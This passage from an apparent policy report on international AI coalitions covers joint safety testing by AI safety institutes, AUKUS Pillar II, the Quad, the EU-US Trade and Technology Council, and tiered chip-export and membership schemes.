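The more useful finding was that a third model, which graded every answer, gave different grades from the human graders in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu, a language of southern India. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the grading model passed the answer because of the warning.

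In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grading model rated the answer acceptable because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewers thought it encouraged a breach of privacy.

Local law caused problems too. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user broke no Canadian law. Institutes have to rewrite a test of lawful behaviour for each country, whereas they can share a test of school mathematics almost unchanged.

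### The third joint test: AI agents

In July 2025 nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States, tested AI agents on tasks that require software tools. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the tests were the network's largest so far. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

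The agents behaved safely in only about 40 percent of the English tasks. In their best languages, one model scored 57 percent and the other 35 percent. The highest scores in the earlier conversation tests were around 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results suggest that a model that is safe in conversation may be less safe when it has tools.

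The two models used for automatic grading disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, usually because they were too lenient, and they often disagreed with each other. In the cybersecurity part, faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that the agents failed. These faults may have lowered some scores, which would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

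Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by November 2026. The network has since published guidance and held meetings, but this is a long time to go without a joint test when developers release new models every few months.

### What members gain

Members learn from one another's mistakes. Before the first exercise, each of the three institutes could reasonably have trusted its own mathematics score. Comparing results showed them which details to settle before testing, so later results from different countries are easier to compare. An institute that trusts another's result also need not repeat the test, which matters most to members with small budgets.

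Members can also influence what the tests cover. Kenya's institute wrote tasks for the third exercise about fraud, phishing and impersonation, risks that it considered important at home.

A member that tests models before release might also run tests for the others. Suppose Kenya wanted to know whether an unreleased model would help criminals write scam messages in Kiswahili. Britain could include Kenya's tasks in its own pre-release test and share the result. But the developer would probably have to agree, and the US government might have to as well. No public agreement commits the American or British institute to do this, so membership makes it easier for a country to ask for such a test but doesn't entitle it to the result.

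### Whether either group is a club

Neither the G7 nor the network is a club in the strict sense, because outsiders can use what they publish. Anyone can read the G7 code, and companies from outside the G7 can report under it, as Infosys of India and AI21 of Israel have done. The network also publishes its methods. Singapore put the prompts from the second exercise online, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance released in Seoul, is a public document that independent evaluators can use to test models, even in countries that have not joined the network.

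Publishing makes sense for both groups because a safety standard works better when more developers and testers use it. But publishing means that neither group can hold members to their promises by threatening to withhold the benefits.

Pre-release access to models would be a club good if the network controlled it, but developers and the US government decide who gets it. Most members appear to have no such access. Britain's comes through a relationship with American companies and officials that it could keep if the network closed.

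Attack details are closer to something the network itself could reserve for members. Canada's institute has argued for openness about how evaluators test, with exceptions for material such as biological or cyber test questions and successful jailbreaks. If the institutes exchanged that material privately, it would be a small club good, most useful to members that can already run demanding tests.

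### Fast standards and missing voices

Small technical groups can move faster than universal bodies. The G7 wrote its code of conduct in about five months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, although the Act is binding and far more detailed. The first joint test took about two months because three teams could meet every week and read one another's code. Chatham House sees a risk that UN talks on AI will produce a weak final text, a common problem when agreement requires consensus.

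The network's later record weakens this argument. Its first guidance came 20 months after the launch and covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. These evaluations are harder to standardise but closer to what governments most want to know about a frontier model.

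The guidance also builds heavily on a draft by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Starting from one member's draft saves time, but it gives that member the most influence over the result. NIST has said that CAISI will argue for American interests in the network.

States outside these groups have even less say. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part continuously in the main international work on AI governance. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classify both the G7 process and the network as selecting members partly by shared values. Both groups' documents are voluntary, so they impose nothing directly on outsiders. But if large developers design their safety tests around these documents, people everywhere will use models that passed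 those tests.

The joint tests offer some evidence that this matters. Adan and colleagues report that automatic grading in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member of the network. Kenya is a member, but its tasks went through Singapore's system and scoring. The people best able to notice grading errors therefore had the least control over the grading. The records do not prove that wider participation would have prevented the errors, since models also have less training text in these languages.

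Membership alone doesn't solve this problem. National wealth doesn't fully explain it either, since Canada, a wealthy country, also had no documented model runs. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise. The network could do this at modest cost for models that anyone can download, but for unreleased models it would need permission from the developers and perhaps from the US government.

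## AUKUS Pillar II, the Quad and the Trade and Technology Council

The G7 and the institutes' network publish most of what they produce. Governments have also brought AI into existing security and trade groups, some of which can share material they would never publish. These groups already have officials, meetings and some trust among members, but their other work usually comes first.

### AUKUS Pillar II

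Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States set up AUKUS in 2021, mainly so that Australia could acquire nuclear-powered submarines under Pillar I. Pillar II pools the three countries' work on other advanced military technology, according to National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). Its subjects include AI and autonomy, quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea systems and hypersonic missiles.

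#### Trials of AI and autonomy

The AUKUS partners held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a swarm to find and track military targets. Engineers retrained some of the AI models while the drones were in the air, and the countries exchanged models. If a British model kept missing a particular vehicle, for instance, engineers could retrain it on new images and pass it to an Australian drone during the same exercise.

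A second trial, in South Australia later that year, tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working when attacked with jammers, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced that they would also put common AI software on P-8A patrol aircraft. The software would process signals from sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines, so that each country's crews could use data from the others' buoys.

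Exchanging models this way requires a lot of trust, because a model trained on military data can reveal what a country's sensors can detect. But a trial is far from regular use. The three governments do not appear to have announced that a jointly developed swarm is in service, and they have published little about how widely crews use the sonobuoy software.

#### The licence exemptions

The clearest result of Pillar II so far is a change in export law. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), American companies normally need a State Department licence to send weapons, parts or technical data abroad, and an Australian company that receives them needs American permission to pass them on to a British company.

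Since 1 September 2024, companies in the three countries have been able to skip these licences if both sides are approved users, the transfer stays within the three countries, and the item is not on an Excluded Technologies List. The Australian government estimated that the change would cover more than 70 percent of ITAR-controlled American defence exports to Australia. Congress had required both partners to have export controls comparable to the American ones, so Australia first tightened its own law.

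The list published in 2024 excluded missile technology, which covers many long-range drones and hypersonic weapons, even though hypersonics is one of Pillar II's subjects. AI software for guiding an excluded missile may therefore still need a licence. In May 2026 the defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps to narrow the list of excluded technologies", according to the US Department of War. Their statement did not name the technologies they intended to remove.

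#### Adding Japan or others

In April 2024 the three AUKUS governments announced that they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II projects, and they later consulted Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. Japan observed an AUKUS exercise on maritime autonomy that autumn. By late 2026 the partnership still had three members.

Secrecy is a large part of the difficulty. A Japanese company working on a shared targeting model would need staff with security clearances, computers that met the partners' standards, and American export licences, because the 2024 exemption does not cover Japan. Japan removed one obstacle in 2024 by passing a law to extend clearances to more people in private industry. It could also join a single project without being admitted to the others.

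#### From trials to equipment

Pillar II's future was uncertain in 2025, when the Pentagon reviewed the whole AUKUS pact and the other members feared that Washington might withdraw. Those fears eased in October, when President Trump confirmed his support, according to 24 Chasa's *Австралия, Великобритания и САЩ с общ проект за подводни дронове*. The Pentagon finished the review in December without publishing it.

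In May 2026 the defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, for uncrewed undersea vehicles. Each country will first develop payloads that also fit the other two countries' vehicles, and later the three will design and build some together, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. The first payloads are due in service in 2027. The partners have not published a total cost, but 24 Chasa reports a British pledge equivalent to $201 million.

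That is far more than Pillar II's innovation prizes. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* lists four companies that will share £3 million for work on controlling undersea systems and making them operate together. British defence secretary John Healey admitted when announcing the signature project that AUKUS had until then talked too much and delivered too little.

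Undersea vehicles need some autonomy because radio signals barely travel through seawater, which makes the vehicles hard to steer remotely. But official descriptions of the project focus on sensors, weapons and common standards. Shephard's *Five years on*, a defence trade press article, identifies shared payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as the likely next priorities. AI may become part of all of these without getting much attention.

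The partners have continued their trials, testing autonomous and crewed systems together off Southern California in October 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*). In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Bryce Barros argues that such experiments are not enough. Barros warns that unless good results lead to decisions about what to buy, Pillar II could generate plenty of activity without consistently giving forces anything they can use.

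Barros recommends that the partners start from a shared military problem instead of a technology. If all three navies struggled to monitor the same stretch of seabed cable, for example, they would first check whether existing equipment or different tactics could do the job, and experiment only on what was still missing. He would judge Pillar II by how well the equipment meets the agreed need and how long it takes to reach its first users. By that standard, the 2023 exchange of AI models was a technical success but has not yet led to a known joint capability.

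### The Quad

The Quad's members, Australia, India, Japan and the United States, first worked together on relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Their officials met as a group in 2007 and not again until 2017, according to Lokmat Times' *Hopeful QUAD leaders will meet in first quarter of 2026* (2025). Their leaders began holding summits in 2021. The Quad has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and India, unlike the other three, is not part of an American alliance.

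#### Technology principles and AI research

In September 2021 the Quad leaders published principles on how countries should design, govern and use technology. They wanted technology to reflect democratic values and respect for human rights, and they opposed its use for authoritarian surveillance. The principles are not binding and contain no criteria for judging whether a particular AI system complies.

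The Quad's main AI research programme, AI-ENGAGE (Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture), is about farming. In 2024 the leaders announced more than $7.5 million for joint research, and by May 2026 the four countries had awarded over $6 million to six international projects, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026). The researchers will use AI, robotics and sensors to develop tools that improve crop yields and control pests. The grants are a real result, but they are small, at about $1 million per project, and no farmers are yet reported to be using the tools.

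AI is one of many subjects on the Quad's agenda. The factsheet's 16 items cover subjects including patrol aircraft, fuel supplies and a port in Fiji, and only the item on farming mentions AI. ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* argues that the group, long criticised for holding many meetings with little substance, is now doing more on fewer issues, such as critical minerals, humanitarian aid, maritime security and undersea cables.

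#### Minerals and supply chains

The Quad has made much larger promises on critical minerals than on AI. In July 2025 its foreign ministers launched a Critical Minerals Initiative to reduce their countries' dependence on any single supplier, but *US, Indo-Pacific partners agree to strengthen maritime, critical minerals cooperation* (Lee, 2025) notes that their statement gave no details. Ten months later they published a framework for mining, processing and recycling. The partners intend to mobilise up to $20 billion from governments and companies, according to *Quad foreign ministers unveil critical minerals, maritime security plans* (Mohan).

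The $20 billion is the most they hope to raise. The United States made a much firmer commitment in October 2026, when it offered $10 million, or 0.05% of that amount, for facilities in India and Southeast Asia that recover minerals from waste.

At the same meeting the ministers launched an effort to find weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware. The leaders had announced a very similar effort in September 2021, promising to map chip production and identify vulnerabilities. The Quad has been slow on telecommunications too. In 2023 it announced a project to help Palau, a Pacific island state, build a mobile network with equipment from several suppliers, but Palau did not choose the suppliers until February 2026.

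#### The quarrel between Washington and New Delhi

India was due to host a Quad leaders' summit in 2025, but the United States had imposed tariffs of up to 50 percent on some Indian goods because India was buying Russian energy. An Indian minister told parliament that the timing of President Trump's visit was linked to the trade talks, according to *Quad holds counterterrorism dialogue; summit still some distance away* in The New Indian Express. The summit never took place, and the leaders did not meet until 17 November 2026, in Manila, more than two years after their previous meeting.

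Despite the dispute, foreign ministers met five times between January 2025 and the Manila summit, according to News India Times' *Trump Hails ‘Phenomenal’ Ties With Quad Leaders* (2026), and the farming research went ahead. Science agencies can award grants without a leaders' meeting, but a larger AI programme would be harder to start without one because it needs money that usually only leaders or legislatures can provide.

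In October 2026, the foreign ministers announced one such programme, the Quad SI Accelerator, to help Indo-Pacific countries gain access to "trusted" AI. Jha (2026) reports in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* that the ministers intend to provide more than $85 million in assistance, partly through the accelerator, but did not say how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money. At $30,000 each, a commonly quoted price, the whole sum would buy only about 2,800 Nvidia H100 chips.

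At the summit two and a half weeks later, Trump said that the accelerator was "working out amazingly well", according to SunStar's *Quad leaders discuss Indo-Pacific security, AI* (2026), though there was little to judge it by at that stage. Hindustan Times' *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity; oppose coercion* quotes Kurt Campbell, who was deputy secretary of state under President Biden, as saying that the Quad had lost ambition under Trump. Campbell is not a neutral judge, because he helped to build up the Quad and served Trump's opponent, but the short meeting and the unfinished funding plan give his criticism some support.

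All four Quad members also belong to Pax Silica, a coalition the ministers praised in the same statement. The Quad's AI work may increasingly consist of helping other countries in the region buy the technology that Pax Silica promotes.

### The EU–US Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States created the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in June 2021, after several years of tariff disputes. They wanted to settle trade problems early and to agree on technology policy where they could. Senior American officials and European commissioners led the council, and its ten working groups covered subjects including standards, export controls, climate technology and small businesses.

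#### The AI roadmap

In December 2022 the United States and the European Union published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. It proposed that experts agree on common terms, work together on standards and ways of measuring AI systems, and track existing and emerging risks. The roadmap set no limits on developers and did not try to merge American and European law.

Common terms were the easiest part to finish. The experts published definitions of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. A shared vocabulary can prevent confusion. If an American standard and a European one both require an AI system to be "robust", a company needs to know whether they mean that the system must resist deliberate attacks, cope with unfamiliar data or both. But courts apply the definitions in the law, so the list could only help companies and officials compare American and European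 rules.

The roadmap's shared vocabulary also could not remove the difference between the EU and US approaches to regulation. The EU was writing the AI Act, which would impose binding duties and fines, while the US administration relied mostly on voluntary guidance from NIST. The Commission could not bargain away a law that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and US officials had no comparable law to offer.

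#### Chip shortages and subsidies

The TTC's work on semiconductors was more practical. During the chip shortage of 2021, carmakers stopped production lines because they couldn't get inexpensive chips. The TTC therefore set up an early warning arrangement for officials to share signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in orders or a new export restriction. When China announced controls on gallium and germanium in July 2023, the two sides used the arrangement to follow both markets. It could help governments react sooner, but it gave them no stockpile and no power to order a factory to supply anyone.

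A separate arrangement dealt with subsidies. Both sides were offering chipmakers large sums to build factories, and a company could exaggerate one government's offer to get more from the other. For example, a company might tell US officials that a European government had offered it $3 billion when the true offer was $1 billion. If the two sides shared their offers, US officials could refuse to match the inflated figure. The arrangement did not cap subsidies, so either side could still knowingly outbid the other.

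#### How the work moved elsewhere

Ministers last met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 and announced they would extend both chip arrangements for three years. They do not appear to have met as the TTC since Trump returned to office in January 2025, although neither side seems to have formally abolished it.

Some of the TTC's AI work had already moved to other forums. In 2023 TTC officials proposed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 took up in its Hiroshima Process. The TTC's Leuven meeting also opened a dialogue between the European AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute, which later worked together in the network of AI safety institutes. The G7 and the network include countries that the TTC could not include, such as Japan, so the move was partly a gain.

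The EU and the US went back to ordinary bargaining over trade and chips. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop the technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The EU made these promises under threat of higher tariffs, so the deal was more one-sided than the TTC, in which the two sides had exchanged information as equals.

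### Trust, breadth and changes of government

The table separates what each group has announced from what people can already use.

| Group | Announced | Tested or under way | Adopted or in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS Pillar II | Undersea payloads from 2027; fewer excluded technologies | AI swarms, robotic vehicles and maritime autonomy | Licence exemptions since September 2024 |
| Quad | More than $85 million in AI assistance; up to $20 billion for minerals | Six farming research projects; the Palau network | Technology principles, which are voluntary |
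| Trade and Technology Council | Joint work on AI standards and risk tracking | Largely moved to other groups | AI vocabulary; early warning and subsidy arrangements, though neither side seems to have reported using them recently |

Of the three groups, AUKUS has the deepest cooperation, and its licence exemptions are the only substantial club good that any of them offers. Its members could agree to the exemptions partly because they have shared intelligence for decades. Extending that trust to a new member is slow, because each partner would have to rely on the newcomer's vetting and computer security. The Quad's members would find it much harder to exchange military AI models under similar exemptions, because India also buys Russian weapons and American officials worry about what Russia might learn.

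But trust has not been enough to turn AUKUS trials into equipment. Each government still buys its own weapons from its own budget, so a model that all three have tested can stall if none of them orders it. The Quad and the TTC never tried to share secrets on this scale and shouldn't be faulted for that. Their problem was that their agendas were so broad that officials could report progress on ports, cables or tariffs even when the AI work had barely moved, and no partner had much reason to complain.

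Changes of government affected the three arrangements differently. Barely a year after Trump returned to office, AUKUS had survived a review that looked hostile, while the Quad's leaders had stopped meeting and the TTC was dormant. Australia had already committed billions of dollars to submarines, and the United States wanted to keep some of its own submarines at the base Australia was preparing. Washington had less to lose in the Quad and the TTC. Trump's personal relations with the other leaders also played a part, so three cases are too few to show how much these interests mattered.

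The legal form of each promise also mattered. A new administration could let the TTC lapse by not scheduling another meeting, but to reinstate licence requirements for Australia and Britain, it would have to rewrite a published regulation that Congress had called for in law.

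## Entry conditions and degrees of membership

Some coalitions are harder to enter than others. Congress required Australia and Britain to match American export controls for the AUKUS licence exemptions, whereas a country can join Pax Silica by signing its declaration.

### Who decides, and what they test

Founders can require every member to approve a newcomer, but then any member can block a candidate over an unrelated quarrel. A majority vote is quicker. Experts applying published criteria would make more predictable decisions, though governments may not want experts to decide who gets sensitive technology.

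Members can test a candidate's values, capability, security practice or past conduct. A values test, such as whether the state is a democracy, is easy to apply but shows little about whether the state's customs officers can catch smugglers. A capability test admits states with something useful to supply, which seems to be how Washington chose Pax Silica's members, but a state with plenty of lithium may have badly guarded data centres. To test security practice, inspectors would check who can enter a data centre and who rents its chips. Past conduct is probably the best guide to how a state will behave, but a state needs several years to build a record.

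Conditions have the most force before a state joins, because it still wants to get in. The EU makes candidates adopt most of its laws before joining, and it has had more trouble disciplining governments that are already members. It can suspend a member's voting rights only after every other government agrees that the member has committed a serious and persistent breach, so two governments in trouble can protect each other. An AI coalition could avoid this by making suspension automatic. For example, if inspectors found chips missing, shipments would stop until the state accounted for them.

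### Admitting the most committed states first

A coalition's depth is how much its members must do, and its breadth is how many states belong. The two usually conflict, because stricter rules put off more states. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that admitting the most committed states first, and others later, can soften this trade-off. A group formed this way can end up with deeper cooperation than one that begins with everybody.

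Suppose five states want safety tests with a strictness of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale. If all five start the coalition together and decide by majority vote, they will settle on 6, because three of them would vote against anything stricter and three against anything weaker. If the three strictest states start it alone, they will settle on 8.

The state that prefers 4 may join later, if access to the members' chips is worth more to it than the cost of the extra testing. Even then it can't weaken the standard, because only two of the four members would vote for that. But once the fifth state joins, three of the five want a weaker standard and can vote it down to 6. A rule that four members must agree to any weakening would keep it at 8. The founders therefore need to set the voting rules before they admit more members.

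This approach is less useful when the least committed state is the one the coalition most needs, as China might be in a halt to frontier development.

### How fifteen AI institutions choose members

Guey and colleagues compared the entry rules of fifteen AI institutions and agreements in June 2026. They rated each one's breadth from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership. For formality they gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how strongly each founding document emphasised various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

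orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Entry rule | Institutions and agreements | Breadth | Orientation | Formality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI, G7 Hiroshima Process, Council of Europe AI convention, network of AI safety institutes | 0.25 to 0.50 | −1.5 to −1.0 | 3 to 4 |
| Capability | OECD AI principles | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
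| Region | EU AI Act, African Union strategy, ASEAN guide | 0.33 | −2.0 to +1.5 | 2 to 5 |
| Club | BRICS statement, Bletchley and Seoul summits | 0.40 to 0.60 | −1.0 to +2.0 | 1 to 2 |
| Open to all | WAICO, China's 2023 AI initiative, UNESCO recommendation, UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 to +2.0 | 1 to 3 |

All the bodies that screen members by shared values lean towards rights and safety, while none of those open to every state does. Guey and colleagues conclude that the bodies that screen members accept a smaller membership in return for cohesion, while WAICO accepts weaker shared norms in return for a broader one. They found that only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combined universal membership with an orientation towards sovereignty and development. But UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all states and scores +1.0, so this finding depends on the cutoff used.

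The index is skewed toward positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A document that fully emphasised all five would score +1, so a positive score doesn't mean a body neglects rights. "Club" is also a vague label for an entry rule, and the EU AI Act is a law that no state can join separately.

The sample is small, and the authors chose it to represent four blocs from more than a hundred bodies. They coded it themselves and have not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores. They scored WAICO from China's proposal, a month before its founding, so its formality score of 1 is out of date. The sample leaves out Pax Silica, AUKUS and the allied chip controls, the coalitions with the most valuable technology to withhold.

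### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most detailed attempt to give states different degrees of access. It sorted countries into three tiers. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* counts 17 close allies and Taiwan in the top tier and about 120 countries in the middle one.

The chip quotas below are in units of Nvidia's H100. They come from *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

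| Tier | Access to advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Top: close allies | Almost no restrictions | Companies based there could receive them under strict security standards |
| Middle: most of the world | About 1,700 a year per company without a licence; 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement; up to 320,000 for approved national companies | Not available to local companies |
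| Bottom: countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | None | None |

Large cloud companies could apply for a separate authorisation that let them build abroad without using up a country's quota. They had to meet security standards, and American companies had to keep most of their chips in the United States. No approved company could put more than 25 percent of its chips in the middle tier or more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country, such as India.

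The top tier left out Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe. A Portuguese company faced a quota that its Spanish competitor did not, though both operated in the EU's single market. Oracle executive Ken Glueck complained that the rule put Israel in the same tier as Yemen. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the rule did not mention any way to reach the top tier.

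A buyer could also get around the rule by setting up several shell companies and ordering 1,700 chips through each. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed cutting the 1,700-chip allowance to about 300. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that critics including the Semiconductor Industry Association considered the whole system unenforceable. The association's members sell chips, so they had a commercial reason to oppose the quotas.

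Most of the rule never came into use. Companies had 120 days to prepare for most provisions and a year for a few, according to BIS (2025). In May 2025, days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

### Gulf deals and the new licence list

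The Trump administration first turned to separate deals, especially in the Gulf. In an earlier example of such a deal, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, in 2024, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the deal, and doubted that officials could manage dozens like it.

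In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions concern each company's security and conduct, whatever its country's general standing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had recommended safeguards that would also keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power, so a Gulf company could meet every security requirement and still face a limit.

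Washington also set a financial condition. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the licences reportedly required both countries to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Buyers therefore have to raise twice as much capital, but Tom's Hardware exaggerates in saying that this would double their cost, because the investment can earn a return. The investment also does not show that the chips are secure.

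In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have applied similar terms worldwide, with tiers based on order size instead of country. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through quickly. Larger buyers would have had to accept inspections, and anyone installing 200,000 or more would have needed talks between governments and an investment in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March.

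The November 2026 rule went back to naming countries. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS added five more, including Malaysia and Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists new terms for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists only the five. BIS removed the old controls on model weights at the same time.

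In the five countries, whether a buyer needs a licence now depends partly on who owns it. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under this exemption, Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one.

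### Observers in Pax Silica

Pax Silica also has degrees of membership, from observers to the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, but there are no published criteria for each level. For example, a political quarrel delayed Italy's move from observer to signatory.

An observer can attend meetings without endorsing the declaration, and signing would bring few further benefits. Taiwan may remain an observer indefinitely, because some signatories might not want to sign alongside a government they don't recognise.

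### Proposals for conditional membership

#### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a more demanding test in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

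National regulators would do most of the checking. They might license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The international body would judge whether each regulator did its job, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses national controls on money laundering. It would not need to inspect developers itself, so their governments would have less reason to fear the theft of trade secrets. Poorer states could ask the body to monitor companies for them.

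A country would also have to write the trade limits into its own law to get its certificate. Usually, each government hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Here the law would impose the punishment by default, and a government that wanted to spare the rule-breaker would have to change it. The drawback is that the club could start to break down if one large market left. If the EU left, for instance, other members would have to stop buying its AI products or weaken the rule.

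Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can see a chip, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. The limits on chip exports would therefore be easier to enforce than the limits on imports.

#### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) would give members more in return. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep outsiders from undermining the rules, for example by refusing to sell them chips. The United States and its democratic allies would lead, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies should be among them.

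Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe warns that benefit-sharing could backfire if a state took chips or model weights and then left, which is a reason to begin with hosted access. The plan also assumes that governments will regulate their leading companies in good faith, which gets harder if they depend on those companies for military AI.

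#### Tiered climate clubs

In Nordhaus's climate club, every member must charge the same carbon price. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) instead proposes that a first tier, ideally the United States and the EU, set its own price. Every other country would have to charge a fixed fraction of that price, called the match rate, or face tariffs. The match rate is 43 percent in the main results.

The matching gives the first tier a reason to do more. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, of which $22 falls on the United States and the EU. On their own, they would pay up to $22 to avoid emitting it. But if each tonne they cut leads other countries to cut another 1.7 tonnes, they avoid 2.7 × $22, or about $59, of damage and will pay up to that amount. This simple calculation comes close to Iverson's result of $60.

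| Arrangement | US and EU carbon price, as a share of the efficient price | World emissions cuts, as a share of the efficient amount |
|---|---|---|
| Every country acts alone | 11% | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the US and the EU | 22% | 9% |
| Tiered club led by the US and the EU | 60% | 32% |

The tiered club achieves more partly because it uses cheap cuts outside the first tier that would otherwise be missed. However, Iverson has to assume how much pressure the first tier can apply before others retaliate. If the United States and the EU did not cooperate with each other, world cuts would fall to 16 percent of the efficient amount.

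Matching could suit AI safety testing, because tests in one country can make people elsewhere safer, but it would not suit a coalition whose first tier wants to stay ahead.

### From observer to full member

Suppose a state with several large data centres wants to join a coalition that shares chips and safety findings. The stages and figures below are invented.

| Stage | What the state must do | What it gets |
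|---|---|---|
| Observer, year 1 | Report every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips | Technical meetings, general testing methods and up to 5,000 chips |
| Associate, years 2 and 3 | Pass an export control law and let inspectors count chips and check customers | Access to closed models and up to 25,000 chips a year |
| Full member, from year 4 | Keep passing inspections and apply the coalition's controls to outsiders | A vote, confidential test findings and no chip quota |

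The quotas limit what the coalition can lose while it is still learning how the state behaves. If the state left after one year, it would keep at most 5,000 chips, compared with up to 55,000 if it left after three.

In year five, inspectors find 2,000 chips missing. New shipments stop immediately, and the state loses its vote on the case. It has six months to trace the chips and prosecute the seller. If inspectors are satisfied, shipments resume without another vote, so no member can prolong the suspension for reasons of its own. Otherwise the state becomes an associate again.

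The state also has to believe that it can become a full member. Suppose full membership is worth $1 billion more than observer status, while the new law and inspections cost $300 million. Ignoring any benefits it gains before full membership, the state will go ahead only if it thinks its chance of admission is above 30 percent. A published test and a deadline for the members' decision would raise that estimate. If a founder can refuse admission for any reason, the state may remain an observer.

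### Do tiers reward compliance?

Tiers reward compliance only if a state can move up by changing something it controls. The Diffusion Rule mostly did not allow this. Portugal could have built the best-guarded data centres in Europe and still remained in the middle tier. India, Singapore and the UAE left that tier because a new American administration dropped the rule, without having to tighten their controls first.

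Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would keep the tiers but put the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland in the top group, raise India's quota and state openly that countries can move up. They would not necessarily publish the exact requirements, because keeping them private could let Washington bargain harder. But a government that doesn't know what will satisfy Washington has less reason to make reforms.

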